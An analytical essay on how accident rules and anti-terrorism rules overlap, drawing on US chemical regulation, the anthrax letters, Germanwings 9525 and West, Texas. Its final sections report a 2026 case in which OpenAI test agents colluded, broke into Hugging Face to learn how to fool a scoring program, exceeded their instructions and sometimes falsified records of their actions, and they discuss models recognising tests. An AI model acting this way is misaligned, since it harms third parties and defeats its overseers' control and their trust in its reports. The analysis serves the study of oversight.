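Biologists have separate words for preventing accidents and preventing attacks. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* cites US government definitions under which *biosafety* protects people from accidental exposure or release, and *biosecurity* protects dangerous organisms from theft, misuse and deliberate release. The two overlap so much in a working laboratory that people find them hard to distinguish, according to *Biological Risks and Laboratory-Acquired Infections*. For example, a record of every vial in the freezer helps staff notice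 when one has been mislaid or stolen. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* argues that countries should combine their rules for the two.

Some measures reduce the risk of accidents but raise the risk of attacks, or the reverse. A fire exit has to open easily in an emergency, but a guard would prefer to keep it locked. An alarm on the door is a common compromise, and a building is more likely to get one if the same people consider both risks.

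Separate departments can also reject measures that are worth having. Suppose that storing less of a poisonous chemical costs a company $10 million a year, and prevents $6 million of expected harm from accidents and another $6 million from attacks. The safety department counts only the harm from accidents and the security department only the harm from attacks, so both reject the measure. But the benefits total $12 million, so the company should go ahead. The attack figure will be much less certain than the accident figure, but the measure would still pay for itself if the true attack figure were $4 million. Reinhardt and Jha hope that a common method will let nuclear operators divide their money across both kinds of risk.

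## One chemical hazard under accident rules and anti-terrorism rules

Dozens of American oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride to make a component of high-octane petrol. Hydrogen fluoride boils at about 20°C, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes it as lethal at 30 parts per million. A large leak, whether caused by a corroded pipe or a bomb, could send a poisonous cloud over nearby homes. Until 2023 these refineries had to comply with two bodies of federal law, one for accidents and one for attacks. Neighbours need to know what is stored there to prepare for a leak, but the same information might help a terrorist choose a target. The EPA has changed its rules on sharing this information three times since the start of 2017 and has proposed to change them again.

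### A refinery under the accident rules

The EPA's Risk Management Program dates from 1996. It covers any site that holds more than a threshold amount of a listed substance in one process, which for hydrogen fluoride is 1,000 pounds. The register had 11,510 sites in 2023. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the program, explains that sites fall under three levels of duties. The lightest is for processes with no recent accident that affected people outside and no homes or schools within reach of the worst case. Refineries generally fall under the strictest, which requires the operator to do the following:

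- **Worst case.** Engineers assume that the largest vessel loses its contents and calculate how far the cloud would remain dangerous.
- **Hazard analysis.** A team works through the process asking what could go wrong and what would stop it, and repeats the exercise every five years.
- **Accident history.** The operator lists the serious accidents of the past five years.
- **Compliance audit.** Every three years, someone who knows the process, who may be an employee, checks whether the site follows the rules. The operator must respond to each finding and correct the faults.
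- **Emergency planning.** The operator coordinates with the local fire service and other responders.

The operator sends the EPA a summary called a risk management plan.

### The same refinery under the anti-terrorism rules

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006 because it considered security at industrial sites inadequate, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued them in April 2007. A site that held enough of any of about 300 chemicals filled in an online questionnaire. DHS then estimated how likely an attack was to succeed and how much harm it could do, whether the attackers released the chemicals on site or stole them. It sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers, which included about 3,200 sites by 2023.

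Each of these sites wrote a security plan for DHS to approve. The plan had to meet performance standards for matters such as fences, deliveries and computer networks, and sites in the top tier had to do more. DHS could reject a plan that fell short, but could not require a particular measure.

The refinery also had to check the identity, criminal record and right to work of employees and unescorted visitors who could reach the tank. DHS compared their names with the government's terrorist watch list, which a company cannot do itself.

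The site's security plan and similar documents became "Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information", which only people with training and a need to know could see. EPA (2024) points out that DHS did not intend this secrecy to cover information that sites produce under the accident rules.

| | Accident rules | Anti-terrorism rules, until July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | How the acid could escape and how far it would travel | Who might release or steal it, and how they would get in |
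| How duties vary | Three levels, by type of process and danger to neighbours | Four tiers, by risk of attack |
| Staff | Train them and show them the hazard information | Vet them |
| Checks | The operator's own audits, plus some EPA inspections | DHS approval of the plan, plus DHS inspections |
| Outsiders | Can see parts of the plan | See almost nothing |

Congress had given the anti-terrorism standards an expiry date. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Sites could keep their guards and fences, but DHS could no longer require them to. Until then, its cybersecurity agency, CISA, had carried out about 160 inspections a month, finding at least one security gap in more than a third of them, and had received about 9,000 names a month to vet. The inspections and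 vetting stopped, though CISA could still offer voluntary advice.

After the lapse, only the accident rules covered the hydrogen fluoride tank. The lapse also weakened the EPA's suggestion the following March that the lack of recent terrorist attacks on chemical sites "may result from the safeguards currently in place", because the EPA was describing the anti-terrorism standards, which had lost their legal force more than seven months earlier.

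### The disclosure dispute

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 made risk management plans public, and the EPA intended to put them online. Security agencies objected that the worst-case scenarios would amount to a list of targets. In 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted access to the scenarios and ordered studies of the risks and benefits of disclosure.

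Two of these studies are dated 18 April 2000. In one, the Justice Department found that gathering scattered public facts in one place would help criminals choose targets. In the other, the EPA found that disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe, partly because people would compare sites and industry would respond. Both findings are plausible, since residents and attackers can use the same information.

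| Year | Decision | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Congress restricts the worst-case scenarios | Scenarios for a limited number of sites, on paper, in federal reading rooms |
| 2017 | EPA adds a duty to answer requests | Anyone could ask any site about its chemicals, accidents and emergency arrangements |
| 2019 | EPA repeals that duty | Information through reading rooms, local officials or freedom-of-information requests |
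| 2024 | EPA restores it within six miles | People who live, work or spend significant time nearby could ask |
| 2026 | EPA proposes to end it again | Anyone could search an EPA website by county or site name |

The 2017 rule followed an executive order that President Obama issued after a fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013. According to EPA's history of the programme, most of the rule's key provisions never took effect. When the agency repealed the disclosure duty in 2019, it cited the Justice Department's assessment and said the 2017 rule had given too little weight to security. It kept a requirement to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a serious accident.

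The 2024 version was a compromise. The EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of worst-case toxic clouds would stop being dangerous within that distance. A refinery could ask people requesting information for a utility bill or pay stub to prove they were local, and had to keep a record of who they were. It then had 45 days to provide the names of its chemicals, their safety data sheets, its accident history, its emergency arrangements and any safety recommendations it had declined to follow. The EPA did not require sites to release audit reports or accident investigations, which could describe weaknesses in the equipment.

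Industry groups objected that people could fake a local address or post on social media what they learned. The EPA replied that rebuilding a national database would take a coordinated effort by people living near every site. This is a good answer to the Justice Department's concern about someone comparing targets across the country, but not to the risk that an attacker who has already picked a refinery could use a utility bill to pass as a local resident.

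The EPA also undercut its own limit when it finished the 2024 rule by launching a website, the RMP Public Data Tool, that gave everyone most of the unrestricted data from the plans. The 2026 proposal would keep the website but remove its map and restrict searches to a county or the name of a site. It would also end the requirements for sites to answer requests, translate information into other local languages and disclose the recommendations they had declined. Residents would therefore learn less about how a refinery handles its known problems, though people anywhere could still look up its chemicals. The EPA also asked for views on taking the website down, though it had warned in 2022 that withholding the data might break freedom-of-information law.

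### What the record of attacks can show

The EPA's 2026 proposal says that the agency cited two studies in 2024 "showing that information availability did not contribute to intentional criminal acts". The 2024 text was more cautious. It said that nobody could tell whether public information had contributed to the attacks, because data on their root causes were not available.

Casson Moreno and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events*, collected 300 events from European and American sources and found that explosives were by far the most common means of attack. Iaiani and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of events involving the intentional release of hazardous substances*, documented 84 events at chemical and petrochemical sites. Excluding pipelines and transport, their database contains no terrorist attack on a North American processing site since the 1970s.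 It relies on public reports, so it may have missed some attacks.

Iaiani and colleagues also found that insiders with permission to enter were responsible for several successful attacks. Hiding the site's chemicals from the neighbours would not have prevented these attacks, because an insider already knows where the acid is, but vetting staff might have. The United States has spent years arguing about disclosure to neighbours and has let its main federal check on insiders at these sites lapse.

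The evidence for disclosure is also incomplete. The EPA cites a 2020 review of research on preparing the public for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, and a 2025 update to it. The update found that education beforehand improved people's knowledge and intention to act, but neither paper measured whether fewer people died. Commenters suggested sending the information to local emergency planning committees instead, but in a 2023 survey about a third of these committees were inactive or of unknown status. The EPA's strongest comparison is with its Toxics Release Inventory, which has published data on sites and their chemicals. The agency judges that this has not increased security risks.

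The record cannot settle the dispute, as a rough calculation shows. The 662 sites subject to the strictest 2024 requirements had accidents costing about $278 million a year. Suppose disclosure cut that cost by 2 percent, or $5.6 million, and that a successful attack would do $10 billion of harm. Disclosure would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of such an attack by more than about 1 in 1,800. Fifty years without an attack cannot rule out a yearly chance of 6 percent, so nobody could detect an increase that small.

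Without better data, it is sensible to judge each item of information by how useful it is to attackers and to the public. Removing the map, for example, makes it slightly harder for attackers to compare targets, but also makes it harder for people to notice a site just across the county line.

### Audits after one accident, two or none

The 2024 rule required a third-party audit after any reportable accident at a site in the upper two levels. It also let regulators demand one if conditions at a site could lead to a release. The EPA's 2026 proposal would abolish that power and offers two options for the rest:

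- **Repeal.** Third-party audits would no longer be a general requirement, though the EPA could still include them in settlements with individual companies.
- **Limited trial.** A site would need one only after two accidents within five years. It would send data on the audit to the EPA, and the requirement would expire after ten years.

Repeal would save industry about $7.5 million a year, and the limited trial would save $1.9 million. Both are small compared with the proposal's total savings of $235 million to $242 million a year, most of which would come from dropping requirements on safer technology.

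The EPA argues that auditing every site that has an accident would waste money and distract staff, because many of these sites never have another. Of 801 sites that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35 percent had another within ten years, whereas only about 6 percent of all registered sites had any accident between 2014 and 2023. A site that has had an accident is thus more than five times as likely as a typical site to have one in the next decade, partly because big sites have more equipment that can fail. This higher risk is a good reason to audit a site after its first accident.

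The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has cited poor compliance audits as a factor in the severity of past accidents. The EPA agrees that some sites audit themselves badly, but it now objects that the board's investigations found only a handful of examples and that there is no data showing outside auditors do better.

The limited trial is meant to produce such figures, but its design is weak. The EPA would compare each site's accidents before and after the audit. Sites picked because they had an unusual number of accidents tend to have fewer afterwards even without an audit, so useless audits would appear to work. It would be fairer to choose which eligible sites to audit by lottery and compare them with the rest. Even then, the trial could detect only a large effect, because only 57 sites had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023.

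The EPA would also remove a rule that bars auditors from taking a job with the audited company for two years. The agency says no data show that the rule prevents accidents, and it worries that the rule shrinks an already small pool of experts. The Gujarat experiment showed that auditors report more honestly when they depend less on the company they check, though it did not test this rule. Under the proposal, the operator would still hire the auditor and would no longer have to send the results to the company's board. If many experts refuse the work, shortening the waiting period would be better than removing it.

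### Holding less of the chemical

*Inherently safer design* means removing a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. An operator can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, keep it in milder conditions, or simplify the process so that there is less to go wrong. The EPA ranks such measures above three others:

| Type of measure | Example at the refinery | What can defeat it |
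|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer | Replace hydrogen fluoride with another catalyst | New hazards from the replacement |
| Passive | A wall or dike around the tank | Damage to the structure |
| Active | Sensors that trigger a water spray | Loss of power, a broken pump or a hacker |
| Procedural | A checklist for filling the tank | A tired worker or a malicious one |

The order suits both accidents and attacks. A saboteur can switch off a spray or ignore a checklist, and neglect can disable such safeguards too, as it did at Bhopal, but neither can release acid that is not on the site.

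On 21 June 2019, a corroded pipe elbow broke in a unit that used hydrogen fluoride at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. The resulting fire and explosions damaged the water sprays meant to catch the acid and threw a 38,000-pound piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River. A control room operator had quickly drained most of the acid into a separate tank, and nobody died, but about 3,300 pounds of the acid escaped into the air.

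The Chemical Safety Board's 2022 report on the accident recommended that the EPA require every refinery using hydrogen fluoride to study safer alternatives. This is the board's most direct criticism of the old rules, which let companies decide whether to do such studies. The EPA adopted the requirement in 2024 and now proposes to withdraw it for existing plants.

The 2024 rule requires all refineries and chemical manufacturers at the strictest level to consider safer technology when they analyse hazards. Some of them must also assess whether the inherently safer options are practicable: refineries using hydrogen fluoride, sites within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and sites that have had an accident since their last hazard analysis. Each site in this smaller group must then adopt at least one practicable passive measure, or something that reduces risk as much. A refinery could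 therefore comply by building a wall instead of replacing its hydrogen fluoride.

The 2026 proposal would keep only the study requirement and apply it only to new processes, but in every industry. The EPA reasons that a design is cheapest to change before it is built. This is true, but the requirement would not apply to the hydrogen fluoride units already running.

The agency also warns that safer technology can move a risk instead of removing it. Sulphuric acid can replace hydrogen fluoride and does not form the same kind of drifting cloud, but the process uses up far more of it, so more acid travels by road or rail. Smaller stocks can have a similar effect. Suppose a plant uses 360 tonnes of a toxic gas a year, and each time workers connect a container there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that everything in it escapes:

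| Container | Connections a year | Average release a year | Largest single release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-tonne rail car | 4 | 3.6 kg | 90 tonnes |
| 1-tonne cylinder | 360 | 3.6 kg | 1 tonne |

Switching from rail cars to cylinders leaves the average amount released unchanged. Leaks become 90 times as frequent, which is bad for the workers who connect the cylinders, but the largest possible leak shrinks to one-ninetieth of its former size, which is far more important to the town. Blowing up one cylinder also does much less damage than blowing up a rail car. But a thief can take a cylinder away on a lorry, and a bomb could break dozens stored side by side. The switch is worthwhile if the main fear is a mass poisoning and the plant spaces out the cylinders and locks them up.

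The EPA is right that each site needs its own analysis, but that is a reason to require the analysis, and the proposal would end that requirement for existing plants.

### Whether safer technology pays for itself

The EPA estimates that the measures themselves would cost the 662 sites in the stricter group $168.7 million a year. Accidents at these sites cost $277.6 million a year between 2014 and 2023, so the measures would have to prevent about 60 percent of that damage to pay for themselves:

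168.7 ÷ 277.6 ≈ 0.61

Including the studies that must come first raises the cost to $208.9 million and the required reduction in damage to 75 percent. The agency says it knows of no data suggesting that the measures would cut damage by even half.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure for accident costs is too low for this purpose. The EPA notes that it leaves out some kinds of damage the agency could not price. It also covers only one decade, during which no American chemical site had a disaster like Bhopal. Such a record includes the Philadelphia refinery's loss, but not the people who might have died if the operator had been slower to drain the acid.

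The proposal also would not address the risks of deliberate releases, which the Office of Management and Budget's entry for it calls "non-accidental chemical releases". That limit is reasonable for a rule about accidents, but it means that nobody counts the harm a smaller tank would prevent in an attack.

Invented figures show how much these omissions could change the result. Suppose that a release killing 5,000 people counts as $50 billion of harm, at the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use, and that the chance of such an accident somewhere among the 662 sites is 1 in 500 a year. If the measures halve that chance, they prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. To cover the rest of their cost, they have to cut ordinary accident damage by 57 percent, instead of the EPA's 75 percent. If an equally deadly attack is just as likely and the measures halve that risk too, the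 figure falls to 39 percent. If both disasters are much less likely than this, the figure stays close to 75 percent.

A 39 percent cut would still be a lot to expect, so the EPA may be right that the 2024 requirement costs too much as written. There is little evidence on whether such rules work. In 2019 the agency found that places with similar rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. By 2022 it had reached the sounder judgement that New Jersey, which has such a rule, had too few accidents in the relevant industries (zero to two a year) to support a conclusion.

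The EPA also says that reportable accidents fell without the new rules, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, a drop of about 40 percent after adjusting for the smaller number of sites. But *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50 percent in recent years. Both can be true, because the EPA's count ends in 2023 and covers only regulated substances at registered sites.

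A requirement limited to refineries with hydrogen fluoride units might be easier to justify. Accidents at these 43 refineries cost an average of $31.8 million per refinery over the decade, or about $1.4 billion in total, roughly half of the damage at all 662 sites. The EPA, however, notes that six of the 43 caused 89 percent of that $1.4 billion and concludes that most of the others manage the danger well. Ten years without a serious accident at one refinery are very weak evidence of that. Still, replacing a unit can cost from $50 million to $900 million, so even for this group, a requirement to study the options and adopt a cheaper safeguard is easier to defend than compulsory replacement.

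The EPA has asked for comments on limiting compulsory measures to processes at "heightened risk". The signs it suggests are an unreported accident, injuries outside the site, several serious violations or substantial property damage. Each of these appears only after something has gone wrong, so a refinery with a clean record would not count as heightened risk even if it kept a large stock of hydrogen fluoride next to a town.

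The proposal was not yet final in August 2026. The law firm Spencer Fane expected at the time that a final rule would come later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Unless a final rule changes the date, sites have until 10 May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 requirements, including those on safer technology and third-party audits.

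## Cases that are neither plain accident nor plain attack

American chemical law has had separate rules for leaks and for terrorists, but some disasters are hard to assign to either. Calling an event an accident usually implies that nobody behind it wanted the harm and that the source of the danger does not adjust to the defences against it. An event can meet one of these conditions without the other, which is easy to miss because rust in a pipe meets both and a hijacker meets neither.

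According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, academics usually separate safety from security either by whether the harm is intended or by its direction. Under the direction test, safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that the surroundings do not harm the system. The two tests classify insiders differently. A scientist who steals a germ from his own laboratory is a security problem by intention but a safety problem by direction. Neither test covers whether the threat adapts, although that largely determines whether a fixed defence will keep working, as Brown and Cox's analysis of terrorists showed.

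Asking about intention and adaptation separately gives four combinations:

| | The source of danger does not adapt | The source of danger adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody behind it wanted the harm | Rust in the pipes at Bhopal | Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug |
| Somebody wanted the harm | A landmine, once laid | A hijacker who studies airport security |

This grid is a working tool for choosing safeguards, not an established classification. The rows show whether a regulator can expect honest help from the people closest to the danger. The columns show whether a safeguard that worked last year is likely to work next year. Antibiotic resistance, which doctors have dealt with for decades, belongs in the top right cell. Nobody wants resistant bacteria, and the threat of punishment can't deter them, but if a hospital relies on one antibiotic, that drug will eventually stop working.

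### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself prove where the spores came from.

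If the FBI is right, most of the laboratory's safety equipment could not have prevented what happened. Sealed rooms and air filters stop germs from escaping by mistake, but they don't stop an authorised scientist from carrying them out. Counting vials helps little more, because someone can remove a tiny sample, grow more elsewhere and leave the vial in the freezer. The laboratory's count was also poor. When it checked its stocks in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that were not recorded in its database.

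Vetting is the obvious alternative, but it can flag far more innocent people than attackers. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that Ivins's history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Such a history is harder to recognize beforehand, among thousands of files. Suppose that one in 10,000 laboratory workers is planning an attack, and that a screening test flags 80 percent of attackers and 2 percent of innocent people. Testing 10,000 workers would flag about 200 innocent people and, probably, one attacker. If everyone flagged loses their job, staff will soon learn to hide their troubles.

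A rule that nobody works alone with dangerous germs looks more useful. A second person can notice both a torn glove and an unexplained flask, and the FBI emphasized the late hours Ivins spent alone in the laboratory before the anthrax letters were mailed. The rule costs money, and a patient insider could wait for an inattentive partner, but it makes an attack harder even when nobody has identified the attacker.

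The letters also show that a danger can move from one cell of the grid to another. The sender could plan around the laboratory's checks, but could not adjust anything after posting the letters. Sorting machines squeezed spores out of the sealed envelopes, and two workers at a Washington postal centre died, partly because officials had not expected sealed letters to leak. From then on the problem was much like an accidental release, and health officials treated it as one, advising about 10,000 people to take antibiotics. The grid is therefore more reliable for classifying the stages of an event than the event as a whole.

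### Germanwings 9525, 2015

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door behind him and set the autopilot to descend. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), from the French accident investigators, records five violent blows on the cockpit door, the first about a minute and a half before the impact. It also shows that Lubitz had selected similar altitudes on the previous flight. This may have been a rehearsal, but nobody noticed because the aircraft was already descending and the selections did not change its path.

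DW's *Germanwings crash* explains that airlines introduced the cockpit locking system after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots collapsed. But hijackers might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so the designers let the pilot inside override it. On the Germanwings flight, this override kept the captain out.

According to FlightGlobal, the BEA accepted that the secure door had contributed to the crash, but judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater risk and recommended no change to the door. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that the investigators consider it impossible to build a system that stops threats from both sides.

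If a hijacking and a deliberate crash by a pilot would each kill everyone on board, the override is worth keeping as long as the hijackings it prevents outnumber the deliberate crashes it makes possible. Germanwings was not the first such crash. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and flew into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people. Yet an unlocked door would not have stopped every such pilot. When an EgyptAir jet dived into the Atlantic in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit within seconds and still could not save it. (American investigators attributed the dive to the relief co-pilot's actions, which Egypt disputes.) The BEA's judgement is reasonable, but it depends on comparing two very small numbers, and the number of hijackings prevented cannot be observed.

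Several airlines responded with a rule like the laboratory one, requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA did not recommend this, and German airlines dropped the requirement in 2017, arguing that the extra movement in and out of the cockpit kept the door open for longer. The rule may therefore be less suitable for aircraft than for laboratories.

The BEA put more weight on what happened before the flight. Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released* says that private doctors knew of Lubitz's severe mental illness but did not tell the aviation authorities, because the rules on confidentiality were unclear. Lubitz hid his illness because he feared losing his licence. The BEA wanted clearer rules for doctors, support for pilots, and some protection against the financial cost of losing a licence.

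These last proposals resemble the waiver that encourages American pilots to report their mistakes. Lubitz had presumably not always wanted to crash an aircraft, and a person who can admit to an illness without losing everything may get treatment before wanting to hurt anyone. So a tool that relies on good intentions can sometimes prevent an attack if it reaches the future attacker early enough, though immunity is useless against a committed terrorist. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody can count the pilots who would have crashed an aircraft if they had not recovered.

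### West, Texas, 2013

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser company in the town of West, Texas. About twenty minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders and others helping them. It also badly damaged a nearby school, nursing home and apartment building, though the school was empty at that hour.

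The investigators disagree about how the fire began. The Chemical Safety Board could not determine the cause, and listed faulty wiring, an electric golf cart and arson as possibilities. In May 2016 ATF, the federal agency that investigates fires and explosives, announced that someone had started the fire deliberately. It reached this conclusion largely by eliminating other explanations, with support from laboratory tests. Critics object that, under the standard American guide to fire investigation, elimination alone is not enough to support a finding of arson.

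Even if someone confessed to setting the fire, it might still be unclear which row of the grid the disaster belongs in. The person may have wanted to burn down a shed and not known that its contents could destroy part of the town. The deaths would then be closer to an accident, even though the fire was an attack.

The choice of remedy depends only partly on whether the fire was arson. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it was arson and a 25 percent chance that faulty wiring caused it. New wiring would then have had at most a 25 percent chance of preventing the disaster. A night watchman who stops half of all arsonists would also have had a 25 percent chance. A sprinkler system that puts out 70 percent of fires, regardless of cause, would have had a 70 percent chance, unless an arsonist had turned it off. The company kept its ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building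 without sprinklers. Concrete bins, less stock, greater distance from the school, and firefighters who knew when to retreat would all have helped, whether the cause was arson or wiring.

The government regulated accidents and terrorism separately, which did not help. The EPA's accident rules covered the company's ammonia but not its ammonium nitrate. The anti-terrorism rules did cover ammonium nitrate, because people make bombs from it, but the company had never told DHS how much it held.

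Liability depends more on the cause, because a company can argue in court that an arsonist was at fault for the deaths. Strict liability for storing explosives could rule out much of that argument. It would not have produced much money here, because the company had $1 million of liability insurance and the damage was well over $100 million.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In all three cases, a person wanted some harm or may have wanted it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the top right cell and is the clearest example so far of a machine in that cell.

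OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. It had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those given impossible problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

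OpenAI first explained the break-in as a search for the test answers. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how each agent had got its answer, and to reject any that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

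The agents also divided up the work. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents joined the attack even though they noted in their reasoning that it was outside what they had been told to do. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had falsified some of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

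The agents changed course when they met an obstacle, shared what they learned and tried to hide it from the scorer. A safety engineer has to plan for that behaviour whether or not the agents want anything.

There is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

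The law against hacking fits such a case badly. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes that hacking a website is an offence only if a person does it knowingly. Hugging Face still needed the same defences it would need against a criminal. Under the directional test, the same event was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security failure at Hugging Face.

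California is suing OpenAI on a theory that does not require intent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before. It blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state argues the company's conduct is a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles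 it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

That reply may help California on the main point. If every lab has identified the problem, it is harder for any one lab to claim that the problem was unforeseeable. A lab only had to foresee that agents with strong hacking skills, running without the usual safeguards, might get out and break into something, not predict the message board or the choice of victim. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The court has yet to rule, and the state's allegations about company culture are harder to prove than its allegations about monitoring.

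METR's findings have limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without this being disclosed in the report. METR also admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

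### Harm from competition and incentives

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) makes a more serious version of OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. It argues that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that failed or the person who abused it, when the causes often lie further back, in the pressures on everyone involved. The paper calls looking at these pressures a structural perspective, and compares it to asking why a slope became so steep instead of what set off the avalanche.

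Their example of an apparent accident is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. But by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and engineers had turned it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting their unit. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company, which lends some support to the complaint about focusing on last steps.

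The wider pressures can matter more than any one person. If each of five competing firms has an independent 20 percent chance of disabling an important safeguard to keep up, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Replacing the managers of one firm with people who would never do it lowers this only to 59 percent. Halving the pressure on all five, so that each firm's chance falls to 10 percent, lowers it to 41 percent.

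Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe harm without any malfunction or abuse. On one reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains worked as intended. AI might have a similar effect if it helped states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles. A government that feared losing its missiles might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

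The objection is weaker against a broad definition of "accident" that includes recklessness. Uber's engineers were reckless under pressure, much like the managers at Bhopal, and liability is supposed to change the incentives behind such recklessness. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company could therefore use the label to blame the race instead of its own decisions.

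The railway example is harder to answer. An auditor would have found the trains in good order, and there was no operator to sue. Of the usual tools, only agreements between the competitors could have made much difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that these require a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, and ways to detect and punish violations. They are right that such harm needs its own analysis, but competition can make all four kinds of danger more likely, so it does not need a fifth cell in the grid. It is also hard to address in practice. A court order in California's suit could make OpenAI test more carefully, but its rivals would be under just as much pressure to hurry and might be more tempted to do so.

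### When an unintended danger adapts

The way people classify AI risks has since changed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, largely overlaps with the top right cell. The operator can be expected to cooperate, but the AI system may work around the safeguards, so some of the tools for preventing accidents need more changes than others.

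Tests need the most. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety framework treats "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as one of the capabilities that could undermine oversight. As with the clean records of reactors, n clean tests of an ordinary machine put its failure rate below about 3/n. If a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves well in all of those, only the rest are informative, and the limit rises to

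3 ÷ [n(1 − a)]

An ordinary machine that passes 300 tests without a failure probably fails less than 1 percent of the time. A model that recognises 90 percent of its tests could fail up to 10 percent of the time and still pass all 300. If it recognises every test, no number of passes can show that its failure rate is low.

Car regulators had this problem with Volkswagen, which programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only during it. Repeating the test would have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, but the remedy is similar. Auditors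 of AI companies should rely less on staged tests and more on samples of ordinary work, and should compare the model's account of what it did with records it cannot alter.

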